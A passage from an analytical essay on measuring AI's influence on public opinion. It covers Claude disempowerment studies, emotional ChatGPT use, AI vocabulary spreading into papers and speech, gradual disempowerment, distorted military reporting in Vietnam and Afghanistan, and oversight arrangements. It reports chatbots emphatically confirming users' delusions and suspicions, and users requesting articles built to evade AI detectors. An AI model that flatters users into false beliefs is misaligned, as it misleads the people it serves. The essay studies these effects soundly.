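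Counting topics still helps to estimate exposure, the least certain number in the earlier attempt to scale up from experiments to a population. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 percent of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting. Only about 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for.

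These are shares of conversations, not of people. If each conversation had an independent 5.75 percent chance of touching on politics, someone who had 20 in a week would have a 69 percent chance of at least one that did. The true figure is probably lower, because the same people tend to raise politics repeatedly, but the share of people exposed could still be far above 5.75 percent. The 0.01 percent figure is also a poor guide to influence, because a voter who asks where two candidates stand on housing may be swayed by how the chatbot describes their positions.

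### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for signs of influence itself. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause one of these problems.

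| Category | What counts as severe |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

The sample was 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe in every category.

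Severe ratings were rare, and the most common, for reality distortion, applied to 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. This estimate assumes Claude's rates apply to other chatbots, which have different users and may behave differently.

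In the reality distortion cases, the AI rarely made up false information. More often it agreed emphatically with what users already suspected, for example that colleagues were conspiring against them or that someone secretly loved them. Users often asked for this confirmation and then built on it. This effect would be hard to detect in national opinion figures, because the AI strengthens different beliefs in different people.

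The researchers also searched for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages the AI had written for them to partners or relatives, then returned to say they regretted it.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain the whole increase.

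However, a change in who gives ratings might explain the increase. For example, users might rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 have distortion potential and 500 are complaints about failed tasks. If better models cut the complaints to 100, the same 50 conversations would make up 8.3 percent of the total instead of 5 percent. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and do not attribute the increase to any particular model.

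In all three categories, users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. Their ratings were also above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but much lower when they seemed to have acted against their values. This is direct evidence that user approval is a poor check on influence, although nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable answer.

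Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. The researchers tested an Anthropic preference model on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the answer it scored highest, from up to 32 for each prompt, barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Training with a preference model may therefore do little to reduce them.

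### Checking the ratings

Sharma and colleagues had one person rate 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three categories and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment. The model gave the same rating as this person 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. Unlike the team that tested the hamlet grades in 1967, the researchers did not question any of the people behind the ratings.

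On a four-level scale, two raters choosing at random would come within one level of each other 62.5 percent of the time. The model's agreement with the human reader was therefore much higher than chance, while the advisers' agreement with villagers was barely above it. But the human reader saw the same transcript as the model. If a user said that her husband was abusive and the AI agreed, neither rater could know whether he was, or whether she would have believed it without the AI.

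Even a small error rate matters in a count of something rare. The 0.076 percent of conversations rated as having severe potential for reality distortion amounts to about 1,140. If the model wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the 110,233 conversations it examined, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes, or nearly half. A check on 50 conversations would probably not reveal such an error rate. In a separate test, the screening model also wrongly discarded about 12 percent of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

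The transcripts also don't show what users do after a chat ends. Someone might send a breakup message Claude wrote and regret it for years without telling Claude, or might show it to a friend and delete it. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow a user from one chat to the next. They consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound because most regret goes unrecorded. That is plausible, but conversations wrongly counted as harmful could offset some of the missing cases.

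Few people can check the results, because outsiders cannot rerun the study on the original conversations. The researchers did publish their prompts, so other companies could repeat it on their own users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, while Anthropic collected the data and reviewed every cluster before sharing it. The pilot left out business customers, as Tamkin and colleagues had, so these studies cannot show what happens when, for example, a welfare office drafts its letters with Claude.

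### Emotional use of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, compared conversations with what users said about themselves. The researchers ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to find signs of emotional use, such as expressions of affection or loneliness. They also received 4,076 replies to a survey of users of ChatGPT's advanced voice feature.

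About 400 people answered the survey and also had enough English conversations to analyse. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of emotional use. This is useful evidence that the classifiers detect something real, because the survey replies and the conversations are different sources. But the 400 chose to answer a pop-up on the website, while the voice feature was at first available only on phones. The comparison also concerns closeness to the chatbot rather than changes in belief.

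Emotional use was concentrated in a small group, a pattern that an average would hide. The researchers examined about 6,000 of the heaviest users of the voice feature. Most signs of emotional use appeared in less than 1 percent of conversations, or never, for the majority of these users. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

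Phang and colleagues also followed the heavy users for up to three months. Most changed little, but small groups showed either more or fewer emotional signs over time. Some of the declines may have occurred because people joined the study on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users, and people selected on an unusual day tend to return to their normal habits. The team could not tell from the logs whether ChatGPT or something else in users' lives caused the increases, which is one reason it also ran the four-week randomised trial.

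### Surplus words in scientific papers

Public text has the advantage that anyone can analyse it. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from studies of the COVID-19 pandemic, which estimated its toll by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They applied it to 15.1 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research:

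1. Calculate the share of abstracts that contain a certain word in each year.
2. Extend the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024, to estimate how common the word would have been without AI.
3. Subtract this projected share from the actual one.
4. Treat the surplus as the minimum share of abstracts that authors wrote or edited with AI.

The word "potential" had a surplus of 5.2 percentage points. Many AI-edited abstracts don't contain that word, so the researchers also counted abstracts with at least one word from a larger group. The surplus was 13.6 points for a group of 291 rarer words and 13.4 for a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights". They concluded that authors had used AI on at least 13.5 percent of abstracts in 2024. The figure was about 5 percent for Britain and 20 percent for China and South Korea. Words with a surplus during the pandemic mostly concerned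 its subject matter, such as "respiratory", but those in 2024 were almost all stylistic.

A minimum can be far below the true figure. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improve on it with a simple correction. If q is the actual share of texts containing a word and p is the projected share without AI, then the share of texts involving AI is at least

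(q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, 50 percent of abstracts contained "these", 17 points more than the projected 33 percent. Even if AI put "these" into every abstract it edited, about a third of those abstracts would have contained it anyway, so authors must have used AI on at least 17/67, or 25 percent, of abstracts.

The researchers then looked for groups of words so common in AI-edited text that almost every such paper would contain at least one, which should bring the minimum close to the true share. In a large collection of open-access papers, they estimated that 68 percent of abstracts and 89 percent of full papers from December 2025 involved AI. Their estimate for abstracts in 2024 was 31 percent, more than twice the earlier minimum, though the two collections of papers differ.

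In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the true share. But real estimates depend on the projection, which now extends three years beyond the last data from before ChatGPT. If authors had started using "these" more often on their own, so that the share without AI was 38 percent instead of 33, the minimum in the example would fall from 25 to 19 percent.

Authors may also pick up AI's favourite words from what they read, so some of the surplus may come from papers written without AI. In that case, 13.5 percent would not strictly be a minimum. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect this effect to be much smaller and slower than that of direct AI use. Borrowed words are a source of error in their estimate, but they are among the most interesting things to measure for anyone studying diffuse influence.

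### AI's favourite words in speech

Unscripted speech is a good place to look for borrowed words, because speakers cannot paste in a chatbot's text. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since extended to April 2026) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that software had classified as spontaneous conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the study built a comparison from words that ChatGPT does not favour but whose use had followed a similar path before its release. A gap that opened after the release suggests that ChatGPT was responsible.

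In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44 percent more common than its comparison 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with an uncertainty range of 22 to 63 percent. The increase was just over 30 percent in education and business podcasts, but sports podcasts had a slight decrease. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly.

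Use of "delve" then fell, and in the last six months of the data it was 15 percent below the comparison level in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below in a general sample. By then people widely recognised the word as a sign of AI, and newer models used it less. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common than before. Someone who had tracked only "delve" might have concluded that AI no longer influenced speech. Researchers therefore need to update their word lists as models change, and keep the old lists to compare results over time.

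The software that identified spontaneous speech was about 90 percent accurate, so some hosts may have been reading from AI-written notes. The researchers also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other synonym 23 percent of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

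Yakura and colleagues note that people pick up words from each other to a similar degree. But a popular chatbot talks with hundreds of millions of people, so its habits can spread much further than one person's. An earlier paper, *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found AI-style words becoming more common in talks at machine-learning conferences as well as in abstracts. Speakers often prepare such talks in writing, so this is weaker evidence that they had absorbed the words.

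### From word choice to belief

AI may also make people's writing and ideas less varied. Sharma and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found such an effect, one by Anderson and colleagues and one by Padmakumar and He. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers used words typical of AI writing much less than papers from English-speaking countries. Holzwarth and colleagues found that by 2025 the difference had almost disappeared. Some variety has been lost, but part of the change may be due to authors getting better help with their English. The researchers worry that reasoning could also become more uniform, but they did not measure this.

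Using AI, writing like AI and believing what AI says are different things. An oncologist in Seoul may ask a chatbot to correct her English, and her paper may then use "crucial" several more times but reach the same conclusions. In principle, all the AI use in the 89 percent could be like this. Someone who has adopted a chatbot's opinion about a new tax may explain it in their own words, and counting words typical of AI would not detect that influence.

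Researchers could get closer to measuring belief by recording the positions people take in public, for example in letters to newspapers about the tax. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found that AI editing can shift a text's position, so the letters might change while their writers' opinions stayed the same. Interviewing some of the writers without AI at hand would show how often this happens.

### Traces in institutions

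Science is relatively easy to study because it produces a huge public record in which each paper has a date. Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length from different parts of papers. In December 2025, 68 percent of passages from Discussion sections showed signs of AI, compared with 32 percent from Methods sections. Researchers use the Discussion to explain what their results mean, so AI is most involved where it could most easily affect interpretation, though the study does not show whether it did. Yakura and colleagues note that "delve" also became more common in peer reviews soon after ChatGPT's release, but this doesn't show that reviewers accepted different papers as a result.

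Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in the online *Pimlico Journal* that found sudden increases in certain phrases in the official record of Britain's House of Commons and concluded that MPs were almost certainly using ChatGPT for speeches. Anthropic's logs also include a cluster of about 50 instances in which users asked for complete news articles, mostly on military and political subjects, that would escape AI detectors. The cluster doesn't show how many people read the articles.

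All this is evidence that people in institutions use AI, or that their language has changed. Changes in their decisions are more important and harder to see. A court could copy AI's phrasing and reach the same verdicts as before, or reach different verdicts in its usual language. To test whether AI changes decisions, researchers could give officials similar cases, some with AI drafts and some without, and compare the decisions.

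### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without a sudden breakthrough or hostile AI. As AI does more of the work in the economy, culture and government, all three depend less on people, and people become less able to steer them. For example, a government that relies on taxes from wages has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed. That reason would weaken if most of its revenue came from automated companies. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in an existential catastrophe.

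Sharma's team, which includes two of the same researchers, suggests an intermediate stage in which people working with AI may outcompete people working without it, even if their work reflects their own values less faithfully. The team also notes that humans could lose control of institutions without AI distorting anyone's beliefs. The low rates of distortion in Claude's logs are therefore not evidence against the theory.

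*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But people who lose jobs or services may vote, strike or sue, and governments may restrict AI in response. Competition between companies and countries would make restrictions difficult, though not impossible. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for regulation and international coordination, so they do not regard the outcome as inevitable.

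Institutions probably also respond to people they don't need economically. Governments pay close attention to pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. Norway remained a democracy after oil became a major source of its revenue, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state depends less on taxpayers. But Norway still needed human officials, police and soldiers, and a state that had automated these jobs too would be a harder test.

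A theory about slow change can seem consistent with almost any present-day evidence, so it is important to choose indicators in advance. The theory suggests the following indicators, but each could also change for harmless reasons.

| Indicator | Change the theory would lead one to expect | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI drafts that officials alter | Falls | The drafts have improved |
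| Share of appeals that overturn a decision | Falls | The original decisions have improved |
| Share of public revenue from taxes on wages | Falls | The population has aged or taxes have changed |
| How closely policy follows public opinion | Weakens | Debt or treaties limit the government's choices |

A further test can separate some of these explanations. Once a year, a welfare office could add 100 drafts with deliberate mistakes to the ones its staff review, and correct any mistakes they missed before sending the letters. Suppose staff caught 80 of the mistakes in the first year. If they altered fewer drafts overall the next year but still caught 80, the drafts had probably improved. If they caught only 50, and the mistakes were similarly difficult, they had become less able or less willing to overrule the software.

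## How findings reach decision makers

When a welfare office finds that its staff no longer catch mistakes in AI drafts, the finding is useful only if it reaches someone who can change how the office works. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, people often softened bad news as they passed it up the chain of command. Sometimes it reached the top, and officials there kept it from the legislators and voters who were paying for the wars.

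### The dispute over enemy strength

In May 1967 the American military command in Saigon estimated enemy strength in South Vietnam at 292,000. The CIA thought the total was probably around 500,000. The command was fighting a war of attrition and predicted that enemy losses would soon exceed recruitment. That prediction would have been hard to defend if its estimate of enemy strength had suddenly risen by about 200,000.

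Most of the gap was in the count of part-time forces such as village militias. The command had kept its figure for these irregulars at 112,760 for a year and a half, while CIA estimators believed there were 250,000 to 300,000. The CIA's own history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, traces the dispute through the cables. Its author worked on Vietnam for the agency in the 1960s and sides with its analysts, but he quotes the military's messages directly.

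In August General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, told Washington that counting the militias would raise the enemy total to between 420,000 and 431,000. He wanted them left out. "We have been projecting an image of success over the recent months," he wrote, and he warned that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from the higher figure. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the section that counted the enemy, had already told a CIA analyst privately that he agreed with the figure of 500,000 but had to keep the total within 300,000.

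The CIA's George Carver took a team to Saigon in September to settle the matter. He cabled that the officers he met were obviously under orders not to exceed 300,000, but a few days later he accepted most of their position. The two sides agreed on a total of 249,000, listed 85,000 political organisers separately and gave no number for the irregulars. Participants still disagree about whether Richard Helms, the CIA's director, ordered Carver to give in. Helms said in 1992 that he had wanted an agreed figure and that it "didn't mean a damn" which one.

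The formal estimate in November put enemy forces at 208,000 at most, compared with 285,000 to 305,000 the year before. Adding back the 85,000 organisers would raise that figure to 293,000, so the change of categories could account for the whole decline. The estimate gave the low numbers in its opening conclusions but explained the change of categories deep in the text. Eight days later General Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the enemy's strength was steadily declining.

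The 500,000 figure is less certain. According to a declassified CIA memo, the agency accepted that the military's figures were too low but was divided over how much too low. One senior CIA official called the evidence for the higher number "spongy", and Carver argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the Tet offensive showed that the agreed figures had been about right. The military also had a reasonable case for leaving part-time village militias out of a count of soldiers, though its own intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, rejected it because the militias caused many American casualties.

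The stronger sign of distortion is that officers fixed the total before they looked at the evidence. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the 300,000 figure in Saigon, later admitted to a CIA analyst that he had never believed it. *CBS and the Defendants Battle Back*, an account of Westmoreland's libel suit against the television network CBS, reports McChristian's testimony that he showed Westmoreland a cable with higher numbers in May 1967. McChristian testified that Westmoreland said it would "create a political bombshell". Westmoreland withdrew the suit before the jury reached a verdict, so no court decided whether he had acted dishonestly.

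Some of the bad news reached the White House, while the public heard that the enemy was shrinking. Defense Secretary McNamara distrusted the military's claims enough to ask the CIA in April 1967 for regular independent assessments. The ambassador in Saigon warned the White House that a leak of the higher figures would be devastating, and the national security adviser told President Johnson that the press might seize on the earlier underestimate.

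Helms's insistence on one agreed number also wasted the independent channel that McNamara had created. Readers would have learned much more from a report that gave both totals, with a sentence on which militias each side counted, than from the single figure of 208,000.

### Losing bad news without lying

Paul McCloskey, a congressman and former Marine, visited the command's headquarters during Westmoreland's time there. He recalled briefings that showed no unfavourable trends. He also recalled a manual on handling congressional delegations, under which staff were to give visitors only facts favourable to the command's performance and withhold any that would make its mission more difficult. Connable, in the volume edited by Williams and colleagues, quotes McCloskey's recollection from 1984 court papers. The account is one man's memory of a document he had seen many years before, and he had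 become a prominent opponent of the war. But it fits well with the cable in which Abrams proposed withholding a number for the same reason.

Written orders of this kind are probably rare because they are seldom needed. In AFSA's *The Five O'Clock Follies*, an American who had been posted to Pleiku, in the central highlands, remembers a briefing in Saigon about a group of supposed defectors. Colleagues in Pleiku had seen these people and knew the story was wrong, but the briefers did not want to correct it. The speaker also describes reports becoming more distorted each time they were passed on.

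Small preferences at each link are enough to do this. Suppose field staff write 50 encouraging reports and 50 discouraging ones, and each report passes through five offices. Each office forwards 90 percent of the encouraging reports it receives and 70 percent of the discouraging ones, perhaps because bad news needs more checking. About 30 encouraging reports and 8 discouraging ones will reach the top. Even if all of them are accurate, the reader will think things are going well in about four places out of five.

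Career incentives strengthen such preferences, though the evidence from Vietnam suggests that their effect varied with rank. Almost none of the district advisers in the 1967 study reported grading hamlets with a superior's reaction in mind. The officers who defended the 300,000 ceiling worked at headquarters, where a number could embarrass a general or a president. An auditor who interviews only field staff might therefore find little pressure and miss most of the distortion.

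The CIA also filtered its own reporting. On 8 December 1967 its Saigon station predicted in a dispatch that a coming enemy offensive would probably be a turning point in the war. A week later Carver told the White House that this was not the agency's considered view and that some of the station's assumptions seemed questionable. The Tet offensive began at the end of January. Carver seems to have trusted headquarters' view more than that of the people closest to the evidence. He had no obvious wish to please the generals on this question.

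### Afghan figures: corrected, then withdrawn

In January 2013 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan reported that Taliban attacks had fallen by 7 percent in 2012, but a month later it admitted they had not fallen. CBS News' *Taliban attacks did not drop in 2012 after all* (2013) reports that the force had removed the figure from its website without explanation and announced the correction only after the Associated Press asked about the missing report. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta had said in December 2012 that violence was down.

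A spokesman blamed clerical errors. The database had left out some attacks on Afghan troops operating without foreign forces. If there were 100 attacks each year, and the database missed none in the first year and seven in the second, it would show a 7 percent fall even if nobody had falsified anything. Afghans were taking over more of the fighting every month, so the omissions would have kept growing, and the apparent decline in violence would have supported the case for handing over to them.

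The force first promised to republish the corrected report. A week later it told RFE/RL that it would publish neither the corrected figures nor any new ones, because its data on Afghan operations were becoming less accurate. It also said attack totals were not the most complete measure of progress, since 80 percent of attacks took place where less than 20 percent of the population lived. Both points are fair, but the force could have kept publishing the figures with a warning about their accuracy, and where attacks took place does not show whether violence was falling.

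A more important measure ended in much the same way. From late 2015 the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR) published the military's figures on how many districts the government controlled. In November 2017 the commander, General John Nicholson, called population control the "most telling" measure of success (Long War Journal, 2019). The goal was for the government to control 80 percent of the population by the end of 2019, according to SIGAR's *Operation Oversight Ep 13 Transcript*. In the last assessment, in October 2018, government control of districts was at its lowest level since the series began, according to Stars and Stripes' *Coalition stops assessing who controls parts of Afghanistan, watchdog says*.

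According to SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2019), the military said it had stopped assessing district control in Afghanistan because the assessments were "of limited decision-making value" to the commander at the time, General Scott Miller. The military also told SIGAR that it had no other product for reporting district control to the command. The few remaining public measures, including attacks and casualties, showed that security had worsened over the winter.

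The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that the military wanted to hide the decline. The United States was negotiating with the Taliban, and a new commander may have had different priorities. The ratings were also weak. Army Times' *Classified or nonexistent* (2019) notes that they rested on regional commanders' opinions, and that in 2017 the military had said that making them more subjective improved the method. SIGAR accepted such limitations, but it called the ratings the only unclassified measure from the command that consistently tracked changes in security, according to NPR's *The U.S. public will no longer have a key data point*. Even if Miller didn't need the figures, members of Congress did, because they had to decide whether to continue a reconstruction effort that had already cost about $133 billion.

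Dropping measures after they worsen creates a false trend of improvement, even if they worsened only by chance. Suppose a headquarters publishes 16 measures, each equally likely to improve or worsen in any year, and stops publishing those that worsen. After two years it will typically have four left, all of which improved in both years. A reader can detect this only by keeping a list of what the headquarters used to publish.

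### A village survey that nobody used as designed

Some of the failures in Afghanistan had little to do with concealment. From 2009 British and American forces used a short village survey called the Tactical Conflict Assessment and Planning Framework, later revised as the District Stability Framework. As White describes it, interviewers asked villagers whether people had moved in or out over the past year, what the biggest problems were, who could solve them, and which kind of help should come first. They were supposed to ask why after each question. Asking who could solve the problems was particularly sensible because it could reveal support for the government or the Taliban without naming either. If villagers began to name the district governor instead of a local commander, that would be better evidence of progress than a new road.

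Thousands of people trained in the method, and many who used it found it useful. But White concludes that none of the new frameworks he examined, including this one, was put into practice as designed. Military orders required the method's use, but many civilian officials, who did not answer to the military, refused. Some units planned their whole deployment around the answers, while others filled in the forms mindlessly. Units that arrived after 2011 used it far less. There was no catalogue of earlier assessments, so a new team could not easily find out what villagers had told the previous one.

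Short tours also give officials less reason to care about lasting results. Dawn's *Kabul continues to lose control over area, people* quotes SIGAR's finding that successes in stabilising Afghan districts rarely lasted longer than the presence of foreign troops and civilians. An officer who served for a year could truthfully report progress and be home before it disappeared. His successor could then report new progress from a low starting point.

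Vague aims also made findings hard to use. White drew on more than 80 interviews with returning personnel and about 20 in Afghanistan, and found no shared idea of the mission. Suppose villagers say in a survey that their main problem is a corrupt police chief. A team that wants less violence this summer might leave him alone because he fights the Taliban, while a team that wants a legitimate government would try to remove him. Each could cite the same survey to support its plan, so a headquarters could not use the results to judge whether the campaign was working. Commanders were also under great pressure to show results on measures they had already chosen.

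White is probably right that the survey disappeared because of institutions rather than the method itself, but this does not show that the survey would have worked. Users complained that being interviewed affected what villagers said, as one would expect when the interviewer might be an armed foreign soldier. The praise came mostly from people who used the survey, not from comparing their districts with others.

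### Narrative, organisation or better research

Connable's remedy, which he calls contextual assessment, is for local staff to describe in words what is happening in their area, and for each higher level to add its own judgement while passing the local accounts up intact. Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) summarises his case that centralised, aggregated numbers are often inaccurate and misleading. A review of *Embracing the Fog of War* in Strategic Studies Quarterly notes that more roadside bombs might mean insurgents are desperate in one hamlet and settling into another, so adding the two increases together would make no sense. The reviewer also points out that much of Connable's criticism would apply to any war, not only counterinsurgency.

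History gives this remedy some support. Province advisers in Vietnam wrote detailed reports that Connable considers more insightful than the hamlet scores, but in 1969 the command limited them to four pages. But narrative can be just as slanted as numbers. In his monthly assessment for September 1967, Westmoreland described how "a determined people" had answered enemy attacks on the election, and he called morale in one region good without offering evidence. The Saigon station's warning about the coming offensive was also a narrative, and headquarters still downplayed it.

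Complete reports would also be too long for a minister to read. If each of Afghanistan's roughly 400 districts sent four pages a month, the total would be about 1,600 pages. Someone would have to summarise them, and would again be selecting what the minister saw. As a partial solution, the minister could read ten complete reports drawn at random, so that no official could choose which ones arrived.

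In *Why Operations Assessments Fail: It's Not Just the Metrics* (2011), Jonathan Schroden, who co-wrote *Are We Winning?* with Mushen, attributes the problem more to organisation and doctrine than to metrics. The fate of the village survey and the changes of method under three successive commanders in Kabul are strong evidence for his view. Better training and continuity would also have helped narrative reports. But a stable organisation can repeat a bad measurement for years, as the hamlet system's long record of optimistic results suggests. In *Assessing War* (2016), Schroden warns from his own deployments that assessments change how the units being assessed behave, and that people often overlook this.

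Quantitative researchers can object that neither stories nor better staffing will show what caused a change. The lottery among Afghan villages and Dell and Querubin's study of bombing in Vietnam identified causes, but both came too late to help commanders.

These remedies can be combined, since each addresses a different weakness. None would have been enough in the autumn of 1967, when officials had both the numbers and the narratives and did not want the public to see them. That problem calls for someone outside the chain of command with the right to publish. SIGAR had that right and used it every quarter, but it depended on the military for its figures on district control. When the military stopped making the assessments, SIGAR could report only that they had ended, amid what VOA described as an increasingly tense dispute between the two.

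### Who may look inside an AI company

AI companies face a version of the same temptation, because their own staff study how products affect users and report to executives who sell those products. Companies do sometimes publish bad news. Anthropic, for example, published the finding by Sharma and colleagues that, among conversations users rated, those with the potential to distort users' beliefs or values had become more common. But outsiders cannot tell how many other studies a company began and left unpublished.

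Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given outside evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

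Anthropic's terms for METR look somewhat stronger, because a delay can matter as much as a veto if a decision or an election comes first. OpenAI's include more organisations, which makes it harder for one friendly assessor to shape the overall conclusions. Neither arrangement seems well suited to studying populations, because these organisations mainly test models or examine their internal workings, and none specialises in public opinion. They could find that a model tends to slant its answers on immigration, but learning whether its users' views have changed would require repeated surveys, a comparison group and probably years of access.

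### Duties under European law

European law comes closer to covering effects on populations. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess systemic risks every year, including harm to public debate and elections, and pay for an independent audit. They must publish the results, although they may remove confidential information. Approved researchers who are independent of commercial interests can also request internal data to study these risks. They must make their findings freely available to the public, so the law protects publication as well as access. Rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

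X is a designated platform, so its duties extend to the feature that uses Grok to explain posts, which Tsirtsis and colleagues had to reconstruct from published code. But platforms do not always provide the access they are required to give. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data.

The law is harder to apply to chatbots, because a private conversation is neither a public post nor a list of search results. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. But if a designation covers only search, researchers might be able to study how ChatGPT uses the web to answer a user's question about a candidate, and not how it helps that user write a letter about the candidate.

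The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. For the most capable models, the code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and biological and other weapons. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

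The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision makers. This clearly covers a government that uses a model to deceive voters, but it might not cover a popular assistant that slowly moves its users towards one view of immigration without anyone intending it. Under the code, developers send full reports to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

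| Arrangement | Who may look | Who may publish | Effects on populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff | METR, with narrow redactions | Outside METR's usual work |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four organisations, within an agreed scope | The assessors, with redactions and possible delays | Only if the scope includes them |
| Digital Services Act | Auditors and approved researchers, for designated services | Researchers, who must make results public | Covered, including elections and public debate |
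| AI Act code of practice | Developers, outside evaluators and the AI Office | Developers, in summary | Covered if strategic, doubtful if unintended |

The Digital Services Act is the most useful of these for studying diffuse influence, but it has the same weakness that SIGAR encountered in 2019. A company that does not have the requested data can ask the authorities to amend the request. Researchers who want to know whether two years of using an assistant changed people's opinions will therefore get little from a company that deleted the old conversations and never recorded which model version each user had.

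## A monitoring plan worked through

Researchers are most likely to get the records they need if they ask before a study begins. This proposed plan is meant to find out whether AI use shifts opinion on twelve public questions, or narrows the range of opinion, in one European country over five years. Its methods have worked separately but haven't been tested together.

Much of the plan borrows from a study of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Facebook (2020) announced the study as a partnership between its researchers and 17 outside academics. NORC's *2020 Election Research Project* describes up to six rounds of interviews with people recruited on the platforms, from a standing panel, and from random postal addresses. With participants' consent, NORC also collected their app-use data, platform logs, and public voting records.

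### Hypotheses that could fail

Before the first interview, researchers record which way the most popular assistants lean on each question. They should test answers, drafts and edits separately, because these can lean in different directions.

The main hypothesis is that people with more access to an assistant move further towards its lean than similar people with less access do. A second hypothesis is that their answers become more alike.

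A statistically nonsignificant result would be weak evidence against either hypothesis, since any small study can produce one. Researchers should name the smallest shift that matters, here 2 percentage points, and reject a shift of that size only if the whole 95 percent interval lies between −2 and +2. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) reported their findings this way in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They paid people to leave one platform for six weeks, found no significant effect on turnout, and could rule out effects larger than about 1.6 points in either direction.

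### A baseline and a panel

Long-running panels can supply some of the baseline from before chatbots. The Dutch LISS panel, for example, has surveyed a random sample of households since 2007 and lends equipment to those without internet access. Researchers could repeat older questions word for word and compare the new answers with how opinion was already moving before ChatGPT.

*Start with the End* (Jasper, Puttonen and colleagues, 2023), a report commissioned by the Dutch army on measuring attempts to influence behaviour, also recommends setting goals and a baseline first. It warns that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, because other events may have caused the change.

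The panel comes from a random sample of addresses, and its members answer once a year, six times in all. Interviewers question a random fifth in person each year. If online answers start to drift from in-person answers, AI agents may be filling in the online questionnaires.

### How many people

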